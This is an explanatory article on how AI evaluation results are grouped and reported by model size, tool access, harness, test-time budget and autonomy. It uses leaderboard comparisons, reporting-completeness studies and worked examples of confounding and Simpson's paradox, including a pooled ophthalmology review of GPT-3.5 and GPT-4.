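# Grouping AI evaluation results by model size, tool access and autonomy level

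## What do evaluators group when they group AI results?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an artificial intelligence system a task, collects its output and applies a scoring rule. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, so that different people can run the same test on different systems. Most of the evaluations discussed here test large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The same training lets them answer questions, write code and issue commands to other software. Developers, government institutes and independent testers publish the scores, often grouped by model size, whether the system had tools, and whether it worked alone or under a person's supervision.

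A heading such as model size, tool access or autonomy level identifies only one of a test's many features. Following a single test through to its score gives an idea of how many there are.

### One software bug, from report to score

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a hypothetical coding task in which the model must fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. A well-known format for such tasks comes from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues' *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of real problem reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the report and the complete codebase, and has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. A grading program applies the patch and runs the project's tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which describes a later benchmark of the same kind, distinguishes tests that failed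 before the patch and must now pass from tests that passed before and must still pass. In the login example, two tests check that the repaired code rejects an empty password and a missing one. The patch also fails if it breaks any test elsewhere in the project.

Somebody chose every part of the process that leads from the report to the patch, which may take dozens of steps. The model outputs a command to open a file, other software runs it and returns the contents, and the model outputs the next command.

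The first option is to group results by model. The usual measure of a model's size is its *parameter count*, the number of trained weights it contains. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only some of its parts, so its total and active counts differ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, the largest of which was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Its name includes both counts, 397 billion weights in total and 17 billion active for each token. The next largest, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion and 10 billion. The first model is more than three times the size of the second by total count but only 1.7 times by active count, so "size" is ambiguous as a heading. *Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, depends on the quantity of training data as well as the number of weights, so a small model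 with a long training run can rank above a larger one.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act. An evaluator can often choose how much they write, and can also set whether they keep it. Wiedmann and colleagues distinguish runs with no reasoning, runs that discard the reasoning after each step, and runs that keep it available for later steps.

A model on its own only turns text into text. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. Many papers call this software a scaffold, and *SIA* (2026), on a self-improving agent, treats the two words as equivalent. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness's work into six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification and governance. For the login bug, this work includes decisions such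 as how much of a long file the model receives at once, which earlier steps remain in its input as the record grows, when the loop stops, and whether anything checks the patch before submission. Smaller decisions also matter, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, give the example of a command with one stray comma, which a strict harness records as failed but a permissive one repairs before carrying on.

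(The word has a second use that can confuse. Anthropic separates the agent harness, which is the software just described, from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades. "Harness" without a qualifier means the first.)

*Tool access* covers the external tools an evaluator lets a model use, such as a terminal, a browser or a code interpreter. The harness connects the tools, but the evaluator chooses them separately, since the same harness can run with or without a browser. Anthropic's login example requires tools that read files, edit them and run tests. Without a tool to run tests, the model would have to submit an untested patch.

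Results also depend on the *test-time budget*, which is the number of tokens, turns or attempts, or the amount of time or money, that a system may use on a task. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, has default limits of 250 steps per task and 60 seconds per command for one version of this kind of test. The number of attempts and the rule for counting them can change the score even when the system stays the same. For example, if a system repairs the login page in 75% of independent attempts, its expected score is about 98% (1 − 0.25³) when at least one of three attempts must succeed, but about 42% (0.75³) when all three must.

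*Autonomy level* describes how far a system works without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as something a developer designs, and sorts it into levels by the user's role. Autonomy is separate from how well a system performs, so a very capable system still has low autonomy if it must consult a programmer before each edit. It is also separate from the range of available tools. The paper describes an agent that can call only a calculator but has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background without supervision. Human help can also come before the run starts, for instance as a note on which file contains the fault, and an evaluator who counts only interruptions will miss it.

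The remaining conditions make up the *deployment context*: safeguards, permissions, network access, hardware limits and users. All of them can affect the result on the login bug. The task concerns a security weakness, so a safety filter may block it, and Zhu and colleagues point out that one company's filter may block a prompt that another company's interface accepts. With an open internet connection, the system might find the published repair and copy it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators also state the credentials and whether the run involved other people or live resources. Limited computing resources led Wiedmann and colleagues to run their Qwen models with weights in a compressed 8-bit format, which keeps the parameter count the same but changes the numbers the model calculates with.

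*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a system's best performance. No single setting controls it. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt, tries several harnesses and raises the budget is doing more elicitation than one who runs the defaults once, and the scores in two reports on the same model can reflect quite different amounts of it.

### The model and the system

Evaluations score *systems*, where a system is a model together with its harness, tools, settings and budget. Guo and colleagues write an agent (a system that acts in repeated steps towards a goal) as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model, or several models working together, and H is the harness. The definition of a system used here also includes the budget, because the same pair can run with a budget of ten steps or a thousand. Usage varies elsewhere. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global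 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, to make an application, so it counts safeguards as part of the system.

For a long time, people could say "the model scored 70%" and be roughly right. Anthropic notes that earlier language models were mainly evaluated with single-turn tests, which consist of a prompt, a response and a grade. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, is one such test. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, an evaluator running it has to choose the wording around each question and sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. The default temperature is 0 in one public implementation that Epoch AI lists, 0.5 in two others and 1 in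 another. Evaluators still have few choices to make, because the test involves no tools, files, agent loop or human help, so the system being tested is little more than the model.

All the distinctions above apply to the login bug. The settings also act differently in a long task. In a one-question test, the prompt template affects the result only once, but in a long task each output changes the files or the record from which the next step begins, and Anthropic observes that mistakes can propagate and compound. A truncated file at step 3 can lead to a wrong edit at step 10 and a failed test at the end, and the score sheet will show only the failure.

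Evaluators can reasonably compare either models or systems, provided they say which. The page for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human annotators, shows the two separately. The full leaderboard accepts any coding system, while a second view compares models that all run in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness with a command line and a simple loop. This harness has also changed over time. Its first version extracted commands from the model's text, its second has the model issue them as structured tool calls, and the maintainers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. Zhu and colleagues describe the choice between models and systems as a choice between asking which model contributes more under a fixed harness and which product performs best end to end.

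### What the evaluator sets, what the model brings, what the run reveals

The variables in the login example differ in who controls them and when their values become known. Some are *set* by the evaluator before the run. These include tool access, test-time budget, the choice of harness, the permitted human help and, usually, network access. Others are *inherent* to the model, mainly parameter count and training compute. The rest are *observed* and have no value until the run has happened. These include the number of tool calls, the tokens consumed and the time taken.

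A row from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived leaderboard, mixes inherent properties, settings and observations. It lists Claude Opus 5 with the mini-SWE-agent harness, a score of 97.00%, and averages per test of $1.29, 1.09 million tokens and 9 minutes 37 seconds. The model's name stands in for its inherent properties, which the row doesn't list. The evaluator set the harness and observed the score, cost, token count and time.

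Budget and consumption are easy to confuse because they share units. An evaluator might set a limit of 250 steps and then observe that a particular run took 40. Autonomy also involves both settings and observations. An evaluator can allow the system to ask a programmer for help and then observe how often anyone intervened. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends reporting this intervention frequency with the results.

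The distinction matters because it limits what a comparison can establish. With a set variable, the evaluator can run an experiment, such as testing the same model on the same task with and without a terminal. This isn't possible with an inherent variable such as size, because an evaluator can't change the size of a finished model and leave everything else the same. Comparing sizes therefore means comparing different models, whose training may have differed in other ways. Choosing models from one family, as Wiedmann and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Observed variables are the most likely to mislead, because they partly reflect how the task went. For example, a model may make 200 tool calls because it is being thorough or because it doesn't know how to proceed.

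Some variables are hard to classify in this scheme. Evaluators can set reasoning effort, but only to the levels a developer offers. When an evaluator reaches a model through an outside company's servers, that company sets the filters and output limits, and the evaluator may not know what they are. Epoch AI counts this kind of access among the sources of variation that evaluators do not control.

### Why group results at all

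The simplest reason to group results is that there are too many of them. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's configuration, with three or four options for each, which gave 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations per task. Readers can't take in 432 scores, but they can use an average for each model size, though each average hides the effects of the other four choices.

To *stratify* results is to split them into groups by the value of a variable and report each group separately. Suppose an evaluator tests two small models and two large ones, each with and without a terminal, which gives eight scores. Stratifying by size alone gives two averages. Stratifying by size and tool access gives four, which show whether the large models' lead is the same with and without a terminal. If the lead differs, statisticians call this an interaction. The scores here are balanced because every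 model was tested in both conditions. If only the large models had used a terminal, the averages by size would have mixed the effect of the terminal with the effect of size, which is called confounding.

Which grouping is useful depends on what the reader has to decide. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Someone buying a coding assistant for a firm needs results for systems like the one on offer, at a cost and level of supervision the firm can accept. The parameter count matters little to that buyer unless the firm has to run the model on its own machines.

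Forecasters want a variable they can project forward, such as training compute or release date, and they need the rest of the test to stay the same. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. METR uses a shared set of tasks and a small set of harnesses within each batch of estimates. When it added tasks and switched evaluation software, it retested models with the new setup so that the effects of these changes would not be mistaken for progress.

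Evaluators need a different selection of results to judge risk. OpenAI separates the claim that a model can plausibly produce a dangerous capability from the claim that its safeguards withstand attack. Testing the first claim requires strong elicitation, with the tools and budget a capable user would have, and refusals can hide the capability. Testing the second requires the safeguards to be switched on and an attacker with realistic resources. Averaging runs with and without safeguards would not test either claim.

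## Which variables do published reports keep, and which do they drop?

Public leaderboards mostly sort AI results by model, but they differ in how much they show about the rest of the system. Evaluators sometimes publish the missing details in a release post or a linked configuration file.

### What leaderboards show

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified appears on several sites with different columns. On SWE-bench's own site, the default view runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, so the harness needs no column. The site also marks open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and runs that its team performed or checked. Vals AI names the harness in each row. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard has separate columns for the agent and the model, and gives the total cost of running each pair on all the tasks. ("Agent" on these sites usually means the harness.)

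Terminal-Bench tests whether a system can do software and systems work through a command line. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark with grants, lists 23 results in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, with the model, harness, reasoning effort, score and total tokens for each, and the total cost for all but one. The cost column is useful because runs with similar scores can have very different costs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both solved 58.2% of the tasks, but Astra's run cost about $3,300 and Sol's about $600. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard for the earlier version 2.1, the second-placed run scored 83.1% and cost $2,059, while the fourth-placed run scored 79.3% and cost $134.

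Readers can't isolate the harness's effect using Snorkel AI's table, because it lists each model with only one harness. All seven OpenAI models ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and no other company's model did. Reasoning effort also varies between rows, and Snorkel AI warns that the token and cost totals aren't adjusted for this.

Details can also disappear when one organisation republishes another's results. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page takes its data from the version 2.0 leaderboard, which lists each model with its harness because the harness can change the score. Epoch AI's chart includes every submitted pair, but its leaderboard and model pages keep only the best pair for each model. Epoch AI's leaderboard therefore doesn't distinguish a model that ten teams submitted, which had ten chances at a high score, from a model that had only one.

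A composite index leaves out more, because it can average over different kinds of tool access. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine tests into one number, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the system works in a terminal, and HLE-Diamond, a set of questions that includes images. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that one test in an earlier version gave models a command line and web browsing through the company's own harness. The test-time budget is easier to find. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model. In the September update, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 42, but GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.25 per task and GPT-5.6 Terra cost $1.40.

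Artificial Analysis also groups models by size, but only open-weight ones. *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* covers models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, and separate pages cover medium models, with 40 to 150 billion, and large models, with more than 150 billion. The classes appear to use total parameters. The German edition of the large-model page gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token, so it would be a small model by active count. That page plots scores against both counts. Reasoning effort also varies within a size class, and three of the four leading entries among the small models are the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at different effort settings.

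The table below compares six of these displays. A dash means that the variable has no column or label of its own.

| Display | Main grouping | Size | Tools and harness | Test-time budget | Autonomy | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, default Verified view | Model | Open-weight models marked | Same harness for every model | Shared configuration, linked | – | – |
| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified | Model | – | Harness named, tools not listed | Cost, tokens and time per test | – | – |
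| Snorkel AI, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Model and harness | – | Harness named, tools not listed | Effort, total tokens, total cost | – | Hardware limits discussed in a separate post |
| Epoch AI, Terminal-Bench | Model, best harness only | – | All pairs in the chart, best pair in the leaderboard | Note that some harnesses control effort | – | – |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Model | Separate pages, open-weight models only | Differ between component tests | Cost, time and tokens per task | – | – |
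| Artificial Analysis, large open-weight models | Size class | Total and active parameters | – | Effort in the model's label | – | Hosting companies listed |

The autonomy column is empty throughout. There is little to record for the coding and terminal tests, because the system works alone from the instruction to the final check. Leaving autonomy out is reasonable for ranking systems, but the results don't show someone who plans to supervise an agent how well it works with help.

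Deployment context can affect a score even when the leaderboard has no column for it. The Terminal-Bench team reports that most remaining errors in version 4.0 are model refusals or outputs that exceeded the token limit, and it removed two tasks because of refusals. A low score can partly reflect a safety filter or an output setting, and the leaderboard row doesn't distinguish these cases from failed attempts.

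### How much information reaches the public record

Researchers have long asked for evaluation reports to include more than a single score. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents in which developers would break down a model's results by conditions such as demographic group. In 2022, Liang and colleagues introduced HELM, an evaluation suite that reported measures such as robustness and fairness alongside accuracy. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice from 2020 to 2025.

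They also built a tool that measures how much of the recommended information is available. It combines records of evaluation runs, descriptions of benchmarks and data about models, including parameter counts where it can find them. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and either 101,843 results (according to the abstract) or 101,955 (according to the main text).

The tool gives each benchmark a completeness score, which is the share of 28 fields that are filled, with partial credit for partly filled fields. The fields cover matters such as the benchmark's purpose, scoring rule and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, which partly reflects the project's own coverage. The project had automatically generated descriptions to draw on for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description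 scored 93% and the others 11%. MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test, had 26 of the 28 fields filled.

A separate check covers whether someone else could repeat a run. The record must include the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens and, for agent tests, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and the run limits were missing from every agent result. Output limits and run limits are both part of the test-time budget, so the information missing most often concerns a variable that evaluators must set before a run can start.

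The tool counts a setting as missing if it isn't in the records the tool collected, even if the evaluator published it elsewhere. Terminal-Bench, for example, states its time limit in a blog post, so the tool counts that limit as missing unless someone copies it into the record for each result. The figures are therefore good evidence that a reader who looks up a score usually won't find the settings with it, but weaker evidence that evaluators didn't publish them.

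Comparability requires at least two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. The tool flags scores that differ by more than 5% and lists any recorded settings that also differ. It distinguishes between disagreements across setups and across organisations. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling variance, so chance alone could trigger a flag on a small benchmark.

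Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party, so few results can be compared. The tool found 181 groups with comparable scores from different organisations on the same metric, and the difference between scores exceeded the threshold in 94 of them (51.9%). GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model. Reuel and colleagues warn that their name matching can make mistakes with benchmarks, and a label that omits the model's size creates the same risk for models.

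The 181 groups aren't a random sample of all results, so the rate of disagreement elsewhere could be higher or lower. For agent benchmarks, 15.1% of results come only from the model's developer, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Agent tests have the most settings that could differ, so an independent score would be most useful there.

### Three model reports against a checklist

When developers release a model, they often also publish a model report, or system card, which has far more room for detail than a leaderboard row. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose some of the most detailed reports at the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

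For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and all three authors then settled the disagreements. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finishing. The table shows how many applicable criteria each report at least partly met on a given test, with examples of what it included and left out.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Included | Left out |
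|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 11 of 20 on a laboratory protocol test, 8 of 22 on long-form biorisk questions | Clear account of a change from multiple-choice to open answers on the protocol test; human scores on a virology test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test; effect of using its easier answer format |
| Anthropic Claude 4, May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the virology test; a threshold for each benchmark | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test; an example from a private 33-question weapons test |
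| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test; scores of earlier Gemini models | Human scores on the virology test |

None of the three gave full details of elicitation, though Reed and colleagues say that many reports provide some basic information. A reader could learn something about how a developer ran its tests, but not enough to judge whether better prompts, a different harness or a larger budget would have raised the score. This is a serious gap in a safety report, because a low score is reassuring only if the developer tried hard to get a high one.

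The virology results in the o3 report suggest that one test condition, the answer format, can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a format with a single correct choice, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct choice. Under that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have hit a ceiling that hid the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be faulted for not following it. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference.

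At least one of the three reports partly met each of 16 criteria, out of 23, and none met the other seven. Competitors had therefore already published much of the information that individual reports left out. The exercise covers only three reports and one area of risk, and the models are now well over a year old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Why variables disappear

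Reports omit some variables because the evaluator doesn't know them. Anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, but leading developers usually don't publish the number for their closed models. This is a good reason for Artificial Analysis to restrict its size classes to open-weight models. It also means that a ranking by parameter count excludes many of the strongest systems. Reasoning effort can be hidden too. Epoch AI notes that some harnesses fix or adjust it during a run in ways that an outside evaluator can't see or correct.

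Other details are known when the run starts but get lost afterwards. Evaluators store results in incompatible formats, and Reuel and colleagues found the same model under names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Anyone comparing scores first has to work out whether these names refer to the same model. Checklists and forms could preserve the settings, but people have to enter the same information repeatedly, and few evaluators have adopted them, so Reuel and colleagues extract most of their fields from existing sources.

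Cost limits what evaluators can measure. The 22 runs with a listed cost in Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench table add up to about $80,000. Running each model in three harnesses would cost roughly $240,000, even without varying reasoning effort. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute support the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard runs, so some of the ranked companies help pay for the ranking. The team publishes its data and its discussions of faulty tasks, which makes it easier for outsiders to check the work.

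Page space and readability are also reasons to leave out some variables. Snorkel AI's table already has eight columns. Adding separate columns for total parameters, active parameters, tools, network access, safeguards and human help would bring it to 14, and many of the new cells would be blank or identical.

Commercial interest is harder to establish as a reason for omitting details. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because the details are commercially valuable or could help attackers. They propose that such developers share the full details with an independent third party, which could then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat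 a run, while the outsiders' records contained only 16.6% of them on average. Secrecy could explain the difference, but so could developers publishing scores in announcements and PDFs that are hard to convert into structured records.

### When one column is enough

A short table has advantages. Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who use evaluation results, and all of those working in policy wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. Artificial Analysis considers its index more useful for comparing language models than any other single metric. It has an interest in saying so, but a reader choosing among dozens of models does need somewhere to start.

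A single column of scores is most reliable for comparing models when the evaluator has held the rest of the setup constant. In the default SWE-bench Verified view, for example, every model gets the same configuration, which the maintainers say they don't tune to raise scores. They also label each result with the harness version, since versions differ in command format and temperature. In version 1 they set the temperature to 0 for models that allowed it, and from version 2 they left it unset. Within one version, a reader can take a difference in score as a difference between models in that setup, but the ranking might not hold in another harness.

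Terminal-Bench has offered a similar option since its first release. Its *Submitting to the Leaderboard* suggests that people who want to test a model rather than a complete agent use Terminus, a harness supplied with the benchmark. It also requires every submission to keep the default time limits.

An evaluator can sometimes show that a variable is safe to leave out. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they seemed to need, then looked for settings that wouldn't affect the final scores. It chose a limit of eight hours for every task, which frontier models now rarely or never reach, so a column for the time limit would add almost nothing. But the calibration didn't cover every part of the budget. Claude Sonnet 5 struggled to stay within its maximum output, and the team hadn't switched on a setting that allows 128,000 output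 tokens, which might have helped, so a report should include the output limit with that model's score.

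## How can grouping by one variable give a wrong answer?

Leaving a variable out of a table is most misleading when the variable affects the score and is unevenly distributed across the groups. The error can be large, as in this invented example. Small models solve 60% of a set of tasks with tools and 20% without, while large models solve 75% with tools and 35% without. Large models are 15 points better in both conditions, and tools add 40 points for both sizes.

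If an evaluator runs every model equally often with and without tools, large models average 55% and small ones 40%, which gives the correct gap of 15 points. But results from many teams are rarely so even. If teams with large models used tools in 80% of their runs and teams with small models in only 20%, the large models would average 67% (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35) and the small ones 28% (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20), a gap of 39 points. The table below also gives the averages with those shares reversed.

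| Invented results | Large models | Small models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tools | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| Without tools | 35% | 20% | 15 |
| All runs, tools in 80% of large-model runs and 20% of small-model runs | 67% | 28% | 39 |
| All runs, tools in 20% of large-model runs and 80% of small-model runs | 43% | 52% | −9 |

Tool access is a confounder in both mixed rows. In the first, it more than doubles the apparent advantage of large models. In the second, it makes small models look better even though they are worse in each condition. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe it as a conflict between comparing two candidates on aggregate performance and comparing them case by case.

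The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Large models score 35% without tools, and tools add 40 points in some share of their runs, so their average is 35 + 40 × (their tool share). The average for small models is 20 + 40 × (their tool share). Subtracting the second from the first gives

apparent gap = true gap + tool effect × difference in tool share.

The true gap, meaning the gap between large and small models under the same conditions, is 15 points, and tool access adds 40 points. In the first mix, the large models' tool share is 60 percentage points higher than the small models', so the measured gap is 15 + 40 × 0.6 = 39 points. In the second mix, it is 60 percentage points lower, so the measured gap is 15 − 40 × 0.6 = −9 points. The ranking reverses once the small models' tool share exceeds the large models' by more than 37.5 percentage points.

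A reader who doesn't know the shares can still use the formula to limit the effect of uneven tool access. The shares can differ by at most 1, so tools that add 40 points can shift the gap by at most 40 points in either direction. If other experiments suggest that tools add only about 10 points on a certain test, uneven tool access could explain only about 10 points of a 39-point gap between sizes.

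Grouping by tools instead of size has the same problem, because size then becomes the confounder. With equal numbers of large-model and small-model runs, the first mix gives 72% with tools and 23% without, which overstates the tool effect by 9 points. The second mix gives 63% and 32%, which understates it by the same amount.

### When the effect of tools depends on size

The formula assumes that tools help both sizes equally. Suppose tools still raise large models from 35% to 75%, but raise small models only from 20% to 40%. The gap is now 15 points without tools and 35 points with them. Because of this interaction, the average gap depends on how many runs include tools, even when there is no confounding. If both groups have tools in 20% of their runs, the average gap is 19 points. If both have them in 80%, it is 31 points. Two evaluators could therefore test the same models on the same tasks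 and report different effects of size, each correct only for that evaluator's mix of runs.

An interaction can also change which group is better. If tools raised small models from 20% to 60% but large models only from 35% to 50%, the large models would lead by 15 points without tools and trail by 10 with them. An average over both conditions would not help someone who already knows whether the system will have tools. Harnesses can interact with models in the same way, and evaluators can measure this by pairing several models with several harnesses.

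Whether model size has the same effect with and without tools also depends on the scale. In the original example, the large models lead by 15 points in both conditions, but they solve 1.75 times as many tasks as the small models without tools and 1.25 times as many with them. Neither scale is correct in general, so anyone claiming that size and tools don't interact needs to specify the scale.

### Tool access and tool use

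Stratifying by everything in the logs, including how the model used its tools, can remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure, because tool use, unlike tool access, depends partly on the model.

In the invented runs with tools, large models solve 75% of tasks and small models solve 60%. Suppose the tasks are software repairs, and the logs record whether the model ran the project's tests before it submitted a patch. Large models ran the tests in 75% of their runs and small models in 50%. In runs with testing, large models solved 85% of tasks and small models 80%. In runs without testing, large models solved 45% and small models 40%. Stratifying by testing therefore shrinks the gap between large and small models from 15 points to 5 in each group.

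The same formula accounts for the difference: 15 = 5 + 40 × 0.25. Here, though, the extra 10 points are a real part of the size effect, because running the tests is one way the larger models succeed. Testing is a mediator, a variable through which size affects the score. Someone deciding whether to pay for a larger model that will have a terminal should use the 15-point figure. The 5-point figure estimates only the advantage that remains when testing behaviour is the same. Even that estimate may be wrong, because a hard task can both prevent a model from reaching the testing stage and make failure more likely. The correlation between tool calls and score has the same weakness.

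An analyst can't tell a confounder from a mediator using the scores alone, because the arithmetic is the same for both. The analyst also has to know how the values came about. If a team decided which models got a terminal, differences in access come from the team's test design, but if every model had the terminal, differences in how well they used it come from the models.

### When nobody knows the size

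So far every model has been in the right size group. But some closed models have no published parameter count, and each way of handling the missing number changes the groups.

The simplest option is to drop models of undisclosed size, but this can also change the share of remaining runs that use tools. Suppose we have 100 large-model runs from the first invented mix, 80 of them with tools, and 70 of those 80 came from closed models of undisclosed size that the analyst in the earlier example somehow knew were large. Dropping those models leaves 10 runs with tools and 20 without. The large models' average falls from 67% to 48%, and their lead over the small models falls from 39 points to 20, even though no model's performance has changed.

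Another option is to guess the undisclosed model sizes. If all runs have tools, the two groups have the same number of runs, and random errors put a fifth of each group's runs in the wrong group, the 15-point gap shrinks to 9. But the errors may not be random. An analyst who assumes that high-scoring models are large will build a relationship between size and score into the groups. A separate "undisclosed" group avoids these errors, but it can contain models of very different sizes, so its average can't help estimate the effect of size.

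Many comparisons group results by the model's name or version instead of its size. For example, OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-4, so it can be compared with GPT-3.5 by version but not by known size. Grouping by version can lead to the same errors, as a medical review of these two models shows.

### A review in which the older model scored higher

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 187 studies of language models in eye care. It pooled results only for diagnosis, where the methods were most alike. In those studies, the model gave a diagnosis in its own words and a grader marked it right or wrong. This left 17 studies with 28 evaluations, each of one model in one study. The pooled accuracy was 0.649 for GPT-3.5 (12 evaluations) and 0.559 for GPT-4 (nine evaluations).

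Across all 28 evaluations the pooled accuracy was 0.594, with an I-squared of 94.5%. I-squared estimates how much of the variation between results is more than chance would produce from the limited number of cases in each study. The calculation starts with a quantity called Q, the sum of the squared distances between each result and the pooled result, in which more precise results count for more. If all *k* evaluations were measuring the same underlying accuracy, Q would be about *k* − 1 on average. I-squared is the excess as a share of the total:

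I² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / Q.

With 28 evaluations, Q should be about 27 if chance were the only source of variation. An I-squared of 94.5% corresponds to a Q of about 490.

I-squared depends on the number of cases in each study as well as on how far apart the results are. If two studies find accuracies of 50% and 70% with 20 cases each, I-squared is about 42%. With 400 cases each, the same 20-point gap gives an I-squared of about 97%, because chance is a much less plausible explanation for it. High values are also common when researchers pool percentages. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) treats 75% as the mark of high heterogeneity, but it also cites a survey of 134 meta-analyses in which the median I-squared was 96.9%.

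A prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, is easier to interpret. Dashti and colleagues pooled 39 dental studies and found an average accuracy of 63.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 67% and a prediction interval of 30% to 92%. The average was fairly precise, but it gave little idea of what the next study would find.

Grouping the ophthalmology review's results by model hardly changes I-squared, which is 90.6% within the GPT-3.5 group and 93.2% within the GPT-4 group. It should have dropped sharply if differences between models were the main source of variation, so most of the variation must come from something other than which model was used.

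### What could have caused the reversal?

Studies that gave both models the same questions found the opposite, with GPT-4 scoring higher than GPT-3.5. Madadi, Delsoz and colleagues entered 22 published cases into both models, and GPT-4 diagnosed 18 correctly (82%) while GPT-3.5 diagnosed 13 (59%) (*ChatGPT Assisting Diagnosis of Neuro-ophthalmology Diseases Based on Case Reports*, 2023). Ming, Yao and colleagues used 104 cases from a Chinese training textbook, and GPT-4 scored 59.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 39.4% (*Performance of ChatGPT in Ophthalmic Registration and Clinical Diagnosis*, 2024). Zhang and colleagues cite both studies. On an 87-question mock exam, GPT-4 scored 69% and GPT-3.5 scored 48% (Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues, *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, 2024).

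GPT-4 leads by 20 to 23 points in these comparisons but trails by 9 points in the pooled results. By the formula, other differences between the studies would have to contribute about −29 points.

Chance may account for some of this difference. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.503 to 0.772 for GPT-3.5 and 0.402 to 0.704 for GPT-4, overlap widely. If the two pools were independent and the models equally accurate, a difference at least this large would appear about 40% of the time. The review is therefore not evidence that GPT-3.5 was better. Chance here includes which cases researchers happened to give each model, so the difference may partly reflect the cases.

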